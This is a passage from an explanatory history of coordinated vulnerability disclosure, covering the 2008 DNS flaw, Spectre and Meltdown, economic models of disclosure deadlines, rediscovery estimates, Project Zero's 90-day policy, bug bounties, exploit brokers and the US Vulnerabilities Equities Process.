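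Engineers knew about this attack but thought it was slow, because after a wrong guess the true answer arrived and the resolver might not ask again for a day. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher at IOActive, found a way to keep guessing. The attacker could ask the resolver about names that did not exist, such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example, and each name forced it to send a new question. A forged reply to any of these questions could also carry a false address for the bank's real site.

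If 100 forged replies arrive before each true answer, the attacker's chance of success on any one question is 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15%. The chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 questions is about 78%, and an attacker could ask that many in seconds or minutes.

Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had defended CERT's vague warnings on Bugtraq in 1994 and now led the organisation behind BIND, the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March 2008, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. CERT/CC helped bring in other vendors. On 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of BIND and many others released patches together.

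The patches made each resolver send its questions from a random port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels on a computer. A forged reply now had to match both the port and the original number. For the attacker in the example above, the chance of success on one question fell to about one in 42 million. The patches also helped protect the embargo. Random ports were a well-known general defence, so anyone who studied the patches could see what the vendors had strengthened, but not how Kaminsky's attack worked.

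Most of the network operators who would have to install the patches had been left out. Kaminsky asked them to act at once and promised to explain why at the Black Hat conference on 6 August. He also asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. In effect, he was asking for the grace period proposed in Christey and Wysopal's draft, and for almost exactly the same length of time.

Some researchers suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating an old problem. To win them over, he explained the attack privately to a few of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano, who then vouched for him. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess about the attack that was close to the truth. Matasano then posted a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon withdrew the post and apologised, but others had already copied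 it. By 23 July an exploit was available in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and attacking computers.

The grace period had lasted thirteen days. Kaminsky had put a test on his website that let visitors check whether their resolver was vulnerable. In the first days after the patch, 86% of those tested were, and by 24 July this had fallen to 52%. People who chose to take the test were probably more alert than the average user, but many operators had clearly used the time to patch. Others had not, including Apple, which did not patch its Mac OS X software until 31 July. At the end of the month, attackers tampered with an AT&T resolver in Texas and sent some users to a fake Google page. H. D. Moore, who had co-written the Metasploit exploit, worked for one of the affected companies.

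Part of this embargo worked very well, as competing companies kept a serious secret for more than three months and released their patches on the same day. The trouble began when Kaminsky had to persuade operators to patch without telling them why. Schneier had predicted that people would dismiss vague warnings, and in trying to answer the sceptics, Kaminsky gave the explanation to the company that leaked it. Dullien's guess suggests that the flaw would not have stayed secret until August anyway.

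### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–2018

The Spectre and Meltdown flaws were in processors, so they affected nearly every kind of computer. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can work out what that data was by timing how quickly the processor fetches different items. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel's processors, let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre, which affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, let an attacker make another program leak its secrets.

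Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported the problem to those three companies on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it granted extensions, and the participants agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Over the summer and autumn, the chipmakers brought in the largest operating-system makers and cloud providers, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

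Those companies had to rewrite basic parts of their systems, so a long embargo was reasonable, but the choice of whom to include was harder to defend. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the problem only in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, were not told at all. Smaller cloud companies had to start work on the day of publication. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, later complained that Intel had kept the main Linux distributors apart, so they could not work together on the problem for months. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

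Intel did not tell CERT/CC either. The coordinator had to write its advice the day the news broke, like everyone else, and at first it told users to replace their processors. That was the only complete fix, but few people could do it. CERT/CC soon changed its advice to installing updates. Intel told members of Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks and had informed only companies that could help protect users. But advising the public also protects users, and a coordinator is supposed to be good at it.

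Work on the repair exposed the flaw before the embargo ended. Linux developers discuss and publish their code openly, and in late 2017 they hurried in a large change that separated the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change would slow many computers down, and outsiders wondered why anyone would accept that. On 26 December an AMD engineer gave a strong hint by asking to exempt the company's processors, explaining that they did not let programs reach protected memory through "speculative references". The Register worked out the flaw from these clues on 2 January, and other researchers were soon reproducing the attack. Google and the chipmakers published on 3 January, six days early and 216 days after Horn's report.

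Google said that its own cloud was already protected. Microsoft had to bring forward a planned restart of its customers' machines. OpenBSD's defence against Meltdown came in late February. Intel had seven months' notice, but on 22 January it asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because the update was making computers restart unexpectedly.

Although the embargo group was small, other researchers found the same flaws independently. Teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology each found Meltdown during the embargo, and Paul Kocher, an independent cryptographer, was among those who found Spectre. The embargo survived because these researchers all reported privately, whereas several embargoes failed in 2026.

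The DNS group's patch concealed its purpose, but anyone who followed Linux development could tell what the Meltdown patch was for. In both cases, what outsiders could infer from the patch mattered more than the date participants had agreed on.

### Six events, and how to tell skill from luck

Participants tend to judge an embargo by whether anything went wrong, but a careless team may be lucky and a careful one unlucky. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC (2021) proposed a way to separate the two in *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. They describe each case by the order of six events:

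- **V**: the vendor learns of the flaw.
- **F**: a fix is ready.
- **D**: users have deployed the fix.
- **P**: the public learns of the flaw.
- **X**: an exploit becomes public.
- **A**: someone observes attacks.

Six events can occur in 720 different orders, but Householder and Spring rule out all but 70. Nobody can write a fix before the vendor knows of the flaw, or install one before it exists. Householder and Spring also assume that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public, and that the vendor immediately learns what the public knows.

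The best order is V, F, D, P, X, A, in which the vendor learns of the flaw first and users have the fix before the public hears of it. This can happen with an online service, where the vendor installs the fix for everybody. The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, in which attacks come first, an exploit then circulates, and the vendor hears about the flaw from the public. The model counts how many of twelve desirable orderings of two events a case achieves. Nine of them put one of V, F or D ahead of one of P, X or A. The other three are P before X, P before A, and X before A. The last is debatable, since a public exploit can cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

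In the 2008 DNS case, vendors knew of the flaw and had a fix ready before the public learned of it. A network operator who patched promptly in July deployed the fix before an exploit was published and attacks were observed, so the case met eleven of the twelve desired orderings of events (V, F, P, D, X, A). For an operator who waited until August, deployment came last and the case met only nine (V, F, P, X, A, D), even though the vendors had done the same work.

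Householder and Spring estimate what luck alone would produce by assuming that nobody tries to influence the order of events and that, at each stage, every event that could come next is equally likely. Four events can come first: V, P, X and A. If P or X comes first, V soon follows under the model's assumptions, so the vendor learns of the flaw before attacks unless A comes first. The chance of V before A is therefore three in four. By the same method, the chance that a fix is ready before the public learns of the flaw (F before P) is only one in nine.

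They then measure skill as the observed rate minus the rate expected from luck, divided by one minus the rate expected from luck. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means success every time. Suppose a vendor hears of flaws before attacks in 80% of its cases. Luck alone would produce a rate of 75%, so the vendor's score is only (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.2. If it also has a fix ready before publication in 80% of cases, its score for that is much higher, at (0.80 − 0.11) / 0.89, or about 0.78, because luck alone would produce a rate of only 11%.

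The measure needs many cases, so we cannot use it to judge how much of the DNS group's 99 days of silence was due to skill. It also depends on the assumption that all possible next events are equally likely, which is convenient but unrealistic. Attackers ignore many vulnerabilities, and a vendor whose products they ignore would score well on V before A without doing anything to earn it. The scores are therefore safer for comparing one vendor's record over time than for ranking vendors.

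## Disclosure deadlines and the evidence on whether they work, 2004–2025

CERT/CC chose its 45-day disclosure deadline without publishing any calculation. Economists and security researchers spent much of the next two decades trying to measure whether vendors hurry when a publication date approaches, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw first.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

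In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Ohio State University law professor Peter Swire (2004) discussed two slogans that cannot both always be true. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire wrote that both clichés "are often wrong" and offered a model to explain when.

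Swire's model rates information on how much its disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The four combinations are listed below with a simple example of each, using Swire's names as given in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters (a road map) | Open source: publish (the design of an encryption method, which outside experts can check) |
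| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret (the route of a troopship) | Information sharing: tell defenders selectively (a new fraud technique that banks warn each other about) |

Swire treated computers differently from military bases mainly because people attacking a computer can try again. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the same ideas, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but survivors and their friends will walk around it, and one of them may post its location on the Internet. Someone attacking a commercial program can easily probe it many times and then tell everyone else what worked, so hiding its weaknesses protects it only briefly. A hidden camera is different, because a burglar can walk past it many times without learning that it exists.

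In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, security specialist Adam Shostack called Swire's paper great but pointed out that its variables could only be rated "high" or "low". He also thought it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. That is a serious difficulty for anyone using the model, since two people who disagree about publishing a flaw will probably classify it differently.

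*Security by Obscurity*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that Swire had slightly misread the programmers' slogan. Cryptographers keep secrets too, but prefer ones they can easily replace. They can change a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked encryption method means rebuilding the system. By that standard, an unpatched flaw is a poor secret to depend on, because the vendor can replace it only by making the repair it was putting off.

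Most unpatched flaws belong in the information-sharing box. Details of Heartbleed would have helped attackers greatly, but they also let CloudFlare protect its customers a week before the public heard. In Swire's analysis, the case for secrecy is stronger where defenders can identify one another and somebody can order them to act. Neither condition holds for users of ordinary software, which is why Vixie had seen no way to inform only "the good guys". A flaw also changes boxes when the patch comes out, since defenders can then do much more with the information. Swire treats disclosure as a single choice, as do Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe in their later comparison with AI research, so his model needs some account of timing before it can be applied to deadlines.

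### Why a vendor patches late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a disclosure deadline affects when a vendor patches a flaw. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period, the time a vendor has before the planner publishes the flaw. The vendor then decides when to release its patch. A quick patch costs more because the vendor has to pull programmers off other work, while a slow patch leaves users exposed for longer. The vendor bears the full cost of patching quickly but only part of the harm from patching slowly, through lost sales and a damaged reputation.

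Let *T* be the length of the protected period and *τ* the day on which the vendor releases the patch. *C*(*τ*) is the vendor's cost of having a patch ready by that day, *L*(*τ*, *T*) is the users' total loss from attacks, and *λ* is the share of that loss that falls back on the vendor. The vendor chooses *τ* to minimise

*C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*),

while the planner wants the smallest possible value of

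*C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*).

The vendor delays its patch as long as another day's delay saves it more than its share, *λ*, of that day's losses. The planner wants the patch released once the saving no longer covers the total losses, which happens sooner when *λ* is below 1. The planner cannot order a patch, but a vendor that knows the disclosure date *T* in advance has a reason to finish by then. Attackers do more damage once a flaw is public, so each day's delay costs the vendor more after *T* than before it.

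An invented example shows how much the disclosure date matters. Suppose a patch released on day *τ* costs the vendor 10,000/*τ* units, so a patch on day 50 costs 200 and one on day 200 costs 50. Until the patch arrives, users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

| Publication date | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
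|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not before the patch | Day 200 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Day 100 | Day 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Day 30 | Day 50 | 200 | 350 | 550 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes 200 days to release a patch, twice as long as the planner would like. With a 100-day deadline, the vendor releases the patch when the planner wants it, and nobody publishes an unpatched flaw. A 30-day deadline produces the fastest patch but by far the worst result, because missing the deadline costs the vendor less than meeting it, and users spend 20 days exposed to anyone who reads the announcement.

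Now suppose that another vendor bears only 4% of its users' losses, perhaps because its customers have nowhere else to go. Without a deadline, it patches on day 500, for a total cost of 520. The 100-day deadline that worked well for the first vendor raises this total to 580, because the second vendor misses it by 25 days. It would have met a 125-day deadline, for a total of 205. A coordinator that sets one deadline for everybody can therefore raise the total cost when a vendor doesn't fear for its reputation, even if the same deadline works well for a vendor that does.

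Vendors often say that they need time to make a patch reliable. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, however, a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, since a vendor may spend the extra time on something else. They also considered the case where some users can protect themselves with workarounds. This usually justifies an earlier disclosure date, because publication then helps those users. But the earlier date can harm everyone who lacks the skill to apply a workaround, like the part-time administrators of 1988, and may raise the total cost.

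The model also assumes that the planner will publish on the promised day. Publishing an unpatched flaw usually harms the product's users at once, while the benefit comes later, when other vendors take the next deadline seriously. A planner who cares about those users will be tempted to extend the deadline, and vendors who know this will ask for extensions.

### Do vendors patch faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested the central claim behind disclosure deadlines, that publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to find when each vendor learned of a flaw, when the flaw became public and when the patch came out. They then compared the estimated chance, before and after publication, that a vendor who had not yet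 patched would do so on a given day.

Publishing a flaw raised the vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day almost two and a half times. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance each day while the flaw was secret, a patch would take 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average to 40 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and severe flaws were patched faster than minor ones. Vendors were slower when somebody other than CERT/CC had published the flaw, which suggests that the publisher's standing also affects how quickly they respond.

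This is much better evidence than the anecdotes of 2001, and it supports Schneier and Weld Pond against Culp, but it does not come from an experiment. Finders may have been more willing to publish flaws that looked easy to fix or that attackers were already using, and vendors would have hurried to fix those anyway. The estimate of 2.5 also describes what happens after a flaw is made public, whereas a deadline is supposed to work beforehand, by making the vendor want to avoid publicity. The estimate is therefore more direct evidence of how much vendors dislike publicity than of what a 45-day warning achieves.

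### What happens to attacks

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras looked for attacks that began before the flaws they exploited were made public. Both worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share them. Dumitras told eWeek that earlier researchers had dated zero-day attacks from the appearance of public exploits, whereas he and Bilge wanted to see the exploits that criminals used. They matched known flaws to the malicious files that exploited them, then searched the records for the first day each file appeared on a customer's machine. If that day came before the flaw was publicly announced, the attack had begun while the flaw was still secret.

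Researchers found 18 zero-day attacks from between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as such. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before the flaws became public, with an average of 312 days. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose "by up to five orders of magnitude", or as much as 100,000 times, according to The Register (2012).

This evidence partly supports both sides of the long-running debate over disclosure. Attackers knew about some flaws long before anyone else, and an early warning would have helped the owners of the machines they broke into. But many more attackers began exploiting a flaw once it was public. In most cases the secret attacks had reached few machines, so secrecy mainly hurt a small number of targeted victims, while publication exposed everyone who was slow to patch.

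Eighteen attacks in four years is a small sample, and the method could only find exploits that left a recognisable file behind. It would miss any attack too quiet for Symantec to identify, and those are the most likely to have lasted for years. The 100,000 figure is the top of the range, and it counts attempts that antivirus software noticed, many of them aimed at machines whose owners had already patched. It therefore cannot be used directly as the harm from publication in Schneier's danger curve.

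*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws that became known through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and let them reach a larger share of the population studied. This supports private reporting over immediate publication, but it does not show that a 45-day deadline works better than a 90-day one, since both begin with a private report.

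### Rescorla's doubt

All these studies assume that people should look for flaws, which Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He pointed out that the usual justification for hunting bugs is that each one found leaves fewer for criminals. If so, discoveries in an ageing program should gradually become rarer as its flaws run out. He examined public records of flaws in several widely used systems and could not rule out that the rate of discovery was constant.

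If the supply of flaws is nearly inexhaustible, removing one hardly reduces an attacker's choice, while publishing it gives every attacker a way to attack unpatched machines. Rescorla told a critic on a cryptography mailing list that a bug a well-meaning finder keeps quiet about causes no intrusions until attackers find it themselves or another well-meaning finder discloses it.

The argument reduces to a comparison of costs. Let *C*<sub>secret</sub> be the damage done while only attackers know of the flaw, *C*<sub>public</sub> the damage done after everyone knows, and *p* the chance that attackers would ever find it unaided. A finder who reports the flaw causes a loss of *C*<sub>public</sub>, because some users will patch late. A finder who says nothing leaves an expected loss of *p* × (*C*<sub>secret</sub> + *C*<sub>public</sub>), since flaws that attackers find tend to become public in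 the end. Reporting is better only if

*p* > *C*<sub>public</sub> / (*C*<sub>secret</sub> + *C*<sub>public</sub>).

If the two kinds of damage are equal, the report does good only if attackers are more likely than not to find the flaw.

Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied that others are likely to find the same bugs one person finds, and said "a lot of experience" had taught him this. Rescorla answered that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. Another participant, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security, thought the real benefit came when the security community learned from its mistakes and found conclusive solutions. Rauch had made a similar point about whole classes of error, and it is a fair objection to the formula, which counts only the individual flaw.

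In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter challenged Rescorla's data and examined whether software becomes more secure with age. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Rescorla had used dates from public databases, but Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw back through the source code to the version that introduced it, so that they could follow old code separately from new.

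Sixty-one percent of the lines in the latest version had been there unchanged since before the study began, and 62% of the reported flaws were in the original code. Reports of those old flaws became significantly less frequent over time, a decline Rescorla had looked for and not found. But the decline was slow. Half of the reported original flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

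So the supply of undiscovered flaws can shrink, at least in a carefully maintained program that changes little, although Ozment and Schechter could not rule out that people had simply lost interest in searching the old code. Most vendors add code faster than OpenBSD's developers do and check it less carefully. Rescorla's doubt still applies to those vendors' products, but no longer to software in general.

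### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's *p* is unknown, but two groups published estimates of something close to it in 2017. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The people who built the collection had kept the flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the flaws outsiders had since found and made public, and estimated the rate at about 5.7% of a given stock per year. An exploit and its flaw survived for 6.9 years on average. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would survive, so its owner could not tell which flaws were likely to stay secret.

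In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when a second person reported it independently. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two discoverers within a year, more than twice the 1% to 9% that earlier writers had given.

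The two estimates differ mostly because the groups studied different flaws. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would last, so they had little use for a bug that anyone with a standard testing tool might find. The browsers and Android attract many researchers, many of them hoping for a reward and running similar tools on the same new release. The groups also counted second discoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart could count one only if it became public, so they missed anyone else who had found the flaw and kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris relied on reports, which left out criminals who kept quiet. Both figures are therefore probably too low for the flaws they describe.

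For a deadline, the important number is the chance of rediscovery during the embargo. If a fraction *r* of flaws is rediscovered each year at a constant rate, the chance over *d* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365).

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw within 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%. At 20% a year, the top of the other range, it is about 5.4%. A coordinator with 100 flaws under a 90-day embargo should therefore expect outsiders to find one or two of them at the lower rate and about five at the higher. A 45-day embargo roughly halves these figures. At either rate, waiting 90 days for a patch carries a modest risk, and waiting another two weeks adds less than one percentage point.

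But the rate is probably not constant. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that for Android alone, nearly 14% of flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days and 20% within 90, and the figure barely rose after that. The 90-day figure is almost four times what a steady rate of 20% a year would give. One likely reason is that a new release or testing tool leads many people to examine the same code at once. Another is that duplicate reports become rare after the vendor repairs the flaw, which would make the later risk look smaller than it is. Either way, someone who finds a fresh bug in a popular product has more reason to worry about the first few weeks than the formula implies. All these figures date from before AI tools began producing duplicate findings in large numbers.

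The estimates also make it possible to quantify Rescorla's comparison. If a flaw would otherwise remain in a product for five years and the yearly rates stay constant, a rate of 5.7% gives about a 25% chance that somebody else finds it. Reporting then reduces expected damage only if secret attacks would do more than about three times as much damage as attacks after publication. At 20% a year, the chance is 67%, and the threshold falls to about half as much damage. The true thresholds are higher because some of the other finders would not attack. Rescorla's pessimism looks reasonable for obscure flaws that only a few specialists could find, but rather poorly supported for the kinds found in browsers every week.

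### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero is the best-known attempt to apply a fixed disclosure deadline at scale. Under the plan Google announced in July 2014, the team would report flaws privately to vendors and publish them after 90 days, with or without a patch. The policy covered Google's own products and those of its competitors.

The first serious dispute came within months. Project Zero reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 13 October 2014. Microsoft planned to release the patch on 13 January 2015, its regular monthly date, and asked Google to wait, but Google published on 11 January. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that this felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer for it.

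Betz was right about that flaw. Even at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, the chance of a rediscovery within two days is about one in 800, so publishing could do Windows users almost no good and might do them some harm. Google's best defence, implicit in the economic model, was that a deadline will not hurry anyone if it is extended whenever a large company asks. But Google had set the rule for its competitors on its own, without the agreement of a neutral body.

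In February 2015 Google relaxed its disclosure deadlines. A vendor that missed a deadline could have up to 14 more days if it had already scheduled a patch within that time, and deadlines no longer fell on weekends or American public holidays. The extension did little to weaken the deadlines' credibility, because a vendor had to name a patch date to qualify. Later changes dealt with what happens after the patch.

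| From | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Publish after 90 days, or soon after the patch if that comes first |
| February 2015 | Allow up to 14 more days for a patch that the vendor has scheduled |
| January 2020 | Wait the full 90 days even if the patch comes early |
| April 2021 | Allow 90 days for the patch, and if it arrives in time, publish details 30 days after its release |
| July 2025 | As in 2021, but announce within about a week that a report exists |

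The 2020 rule was meant to encourage vendors to patch early, and it gave users more time to install early patches. Tim Willis, who ran the team's policy, admitted in *Policy and Disclosure: 2021 Edition* that patches had not arrived noticeably faster. Vendors also still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. Under the 2020 rule, users had 70 days to update before the details appeared if the vendor patched on day 20, but only five if it patched on day 85. The 2021 rule, usually written 90+30, gave them 30 days in both cases. If the vendor had no patch by day 90 and no grace period, Project Zero published immediately. For a flaw that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

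The 30-day delay revived the grace period in Christey and Wysopal's abandoned 2002 draft, which was also 30 days. It has the same weakness, because skilled attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so the delay mainly protects users from the "relative novices" Culp had worried about.

### Google's figures

When Project Zero started, some fixes took more than six months. In February 2015 the team reported that vendors had taken 90 days or less to fix 85% of the first 154 flaws they repaired from its reports. The share was 95% for the 73 flaws reported and fixed since the previous October. In January 2020 the team put the share at 97.7%.

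Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws they repaired in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Over 2019 to 2021, the average was 25 days for Linux and 83 for Microsoft. Microsoft, which had a monthly release schedule, was finishing just before the deadline, as one would expect if the deadline mattered to it. Linux's developers finished so far ahead of the deadline that it probably made little difference to them.

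These numbers are encouraging, but Google was reporting on its own policy and had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Vendors also got better at delivering updates during those years for many reasons. Project Zero's reports were unusually good, often came with working test code, and were sent by a company that no vendor could ignore. A student who emails the same vendor with the same 90-day limit may have a very different experience. The figures do show that 90 days is long enough for large vendors to repair nearly all the flaws that a skilled team sends them, which many vendors would have disputed before 2014.

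### Announcing the report itself

A vendor can meet the deadline and still leave most people exposed. Many products contain other suppliers' code, as thousands of websites and devices did with OpenSSL. After the supplier repairs its own version, a phone maker, for example, still has to notice the change, add it to its own software, test it and send it out. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap" in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* and argued that a flaw isn't fixed until the patch is on the user's device.

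Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried to shorten that gap by publishing a short notice about a week after each report. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It omits technical details and the severity of the flaw. A phone maker that sees its supplier listed can ask what is coming and set aside time for it.

Willis acknowledged that a vendor with no such downstream customers would get unwelcome attention for a problem that only it could solve, but said that these vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports. He did not think the notices would help attackers. That seems right for a product as large as Windows, which everybody already assumes contains undiscovered flaws. But attackers get a much better clue from learning that Project Zero has found a flaw in a library of a few thousand lines, and Dullien had needed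 little more than that kind of clue to guess Kaminsky's attack in 2008. Google introduced the policy as a trial.

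## Bounties, exploit brokers and governments as recipients, 2010–2026

Google pays Project Zero's researchers a salary, so they lose no money by reporting flaws to vendors. An independent finder with a serious iPhone flaw may give up several million dollars by doing the same. Most buyers at that price are brokers who supply governments. Coordinated disclosure has to compete with these brokers and with governments that find flaws themselves or require vendors to report them.

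### What a report is worth

In January 2010 Google began paying outsiders for flaws in its Chromium browser, usually $500 each. Microsoft resisted doing so until June 2013, when Katie Moussouris set up a programme that paid up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defences. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounties for other vendors. HackerOne reported that its median payment in 2023 was $500, though large awards get the publicity.

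An exploit broker buys exploits from finders and resells them, mainly to police forces, intelligence agencies and militaries. In 2012 the Forbes journalist Andy Greenberg collected estimates of what such buyers paid. Two brokers, Zerodium in the United States and Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, later advertised their prices. The highest offers for an iPhone exploit were roughly these:

| Year | Apple's bounty | Brokers and their customers |
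|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None | $100,000–250,000 (Forbes estimate) |
| 2016 | $200,000 | $1.5 million (Zerodium) |
| 2019 | $1 million | $2 million (Zerodium) |
| 2024–2025 | $2 million, plus bonuses | $5–7 million (Crowdfense) |

The gap between the broker's price and a bounty is smaller than it looks, because the broker wants a finished set of exploits that reliably takes over a phone, while most bounties require only a report and a demonstration. Brokers and their customers also tend to pay in instalments. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that a Russian finder sold the company an exploit for Adobe's Flash software in 2013 for $45,000, paid over three months. A buyer who pays this way can stop if the vendor patches the flaw, so the seller has a financial reason to hope that nobody reports it.

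Moussouris has argued that vendors should not try to outbid brokers, because a vendor that paid more for bugs than for engineers would give its own staff a reason to quit and hunt bugs. In any case, most finders are choosing between a modest payment and none. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure law, the code-hosting company GitHub cut its public reward for a critical flaw in July 2026 from between $20,000 and $30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, and kept its top rewards for invited researchers.

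### Bounties that never let the finder publish

In March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, told the video-call company Zoom that any website could switch on a Mac user's camera by adding the user to a call. He gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw. Zoom offered him a bounty, but he turned it down because the terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a patch. He published on 8 July. Zoom defended its design, then removed the faulty component a day later. The component stayed on a Mac even after the owner had deleted Zoom, and without publication, people who had deleted Zoom would have had no reason to look for it.

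Zoom's embargo would have lasted until Zoom chose to end it. Secrecy terms like these also take away the finder's main way to hurry a vendor. In the economic model of Arora, Telang and Xu, such terms make the protected period endless.

Moussouris, who had once worked for HackerOne, complained in CSO Online in 2020 that vendors were using bounty platforms to buy silence. The legal scholar Amit Elazari examined bounty contracts and found that many exposed finders to lawsuits for testing the vendor had invited. She wanted vendors to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. But where that promise covers only people who follow the programme's terms, a finder who breaks the secrecy clause may lose legal protection as well as the bounty. AI companies have since put secrecy terms in their own bounties.

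Vendors have reasons for these terms. Published details help attackers reach users who have not yet patched. A private bounty may let outsiders test an unreleased product or a system that holds customers' records, which few companies would allow without a promise of confidentiality. If the flaw is in an online service, the vendor can repair it for everyone, so customers have nothing to install. These reasons justify a delay, and sometimes withholding customer data or exploit code permanently, but they do not justify a permanent ban on describing the flaw, because customers may need to know that their data was exposed and other vendors may have made the same mistake.

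Uber used its bounty programme to conceal a data breach. In 2016 two hackers stole records on 57 million of its users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign secrecy agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime.

Secrecy agreements can also affect research that is already public. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology to take down an article and code about an iPhone flaw that Apple cannot patch. Magnet Forensics had sued, alleging that the work came from a secret technique that one of its former contractors had seen. Paradigm Shift said its research was independent. The judge had so far found only that Magnet was likely to win. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that existing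 safe harbours cover anti-hacking laws but not contract or trade secret claims.

### The US equities process and EternalBlue

A government agency that finds a flaw can tell the vendor or use the flaw to break into computers. In 2010 the US government wrote rules for deciding which to do, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is a US government term for the interests each agency has at stake. The process stayed secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed.

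The process was mostly unused for its first few years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and only internally, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Under the 2010 rules, an agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. The agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw if that is the decision; otherwise, the board reconsiders it every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, the board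 has one business day to reconsider.

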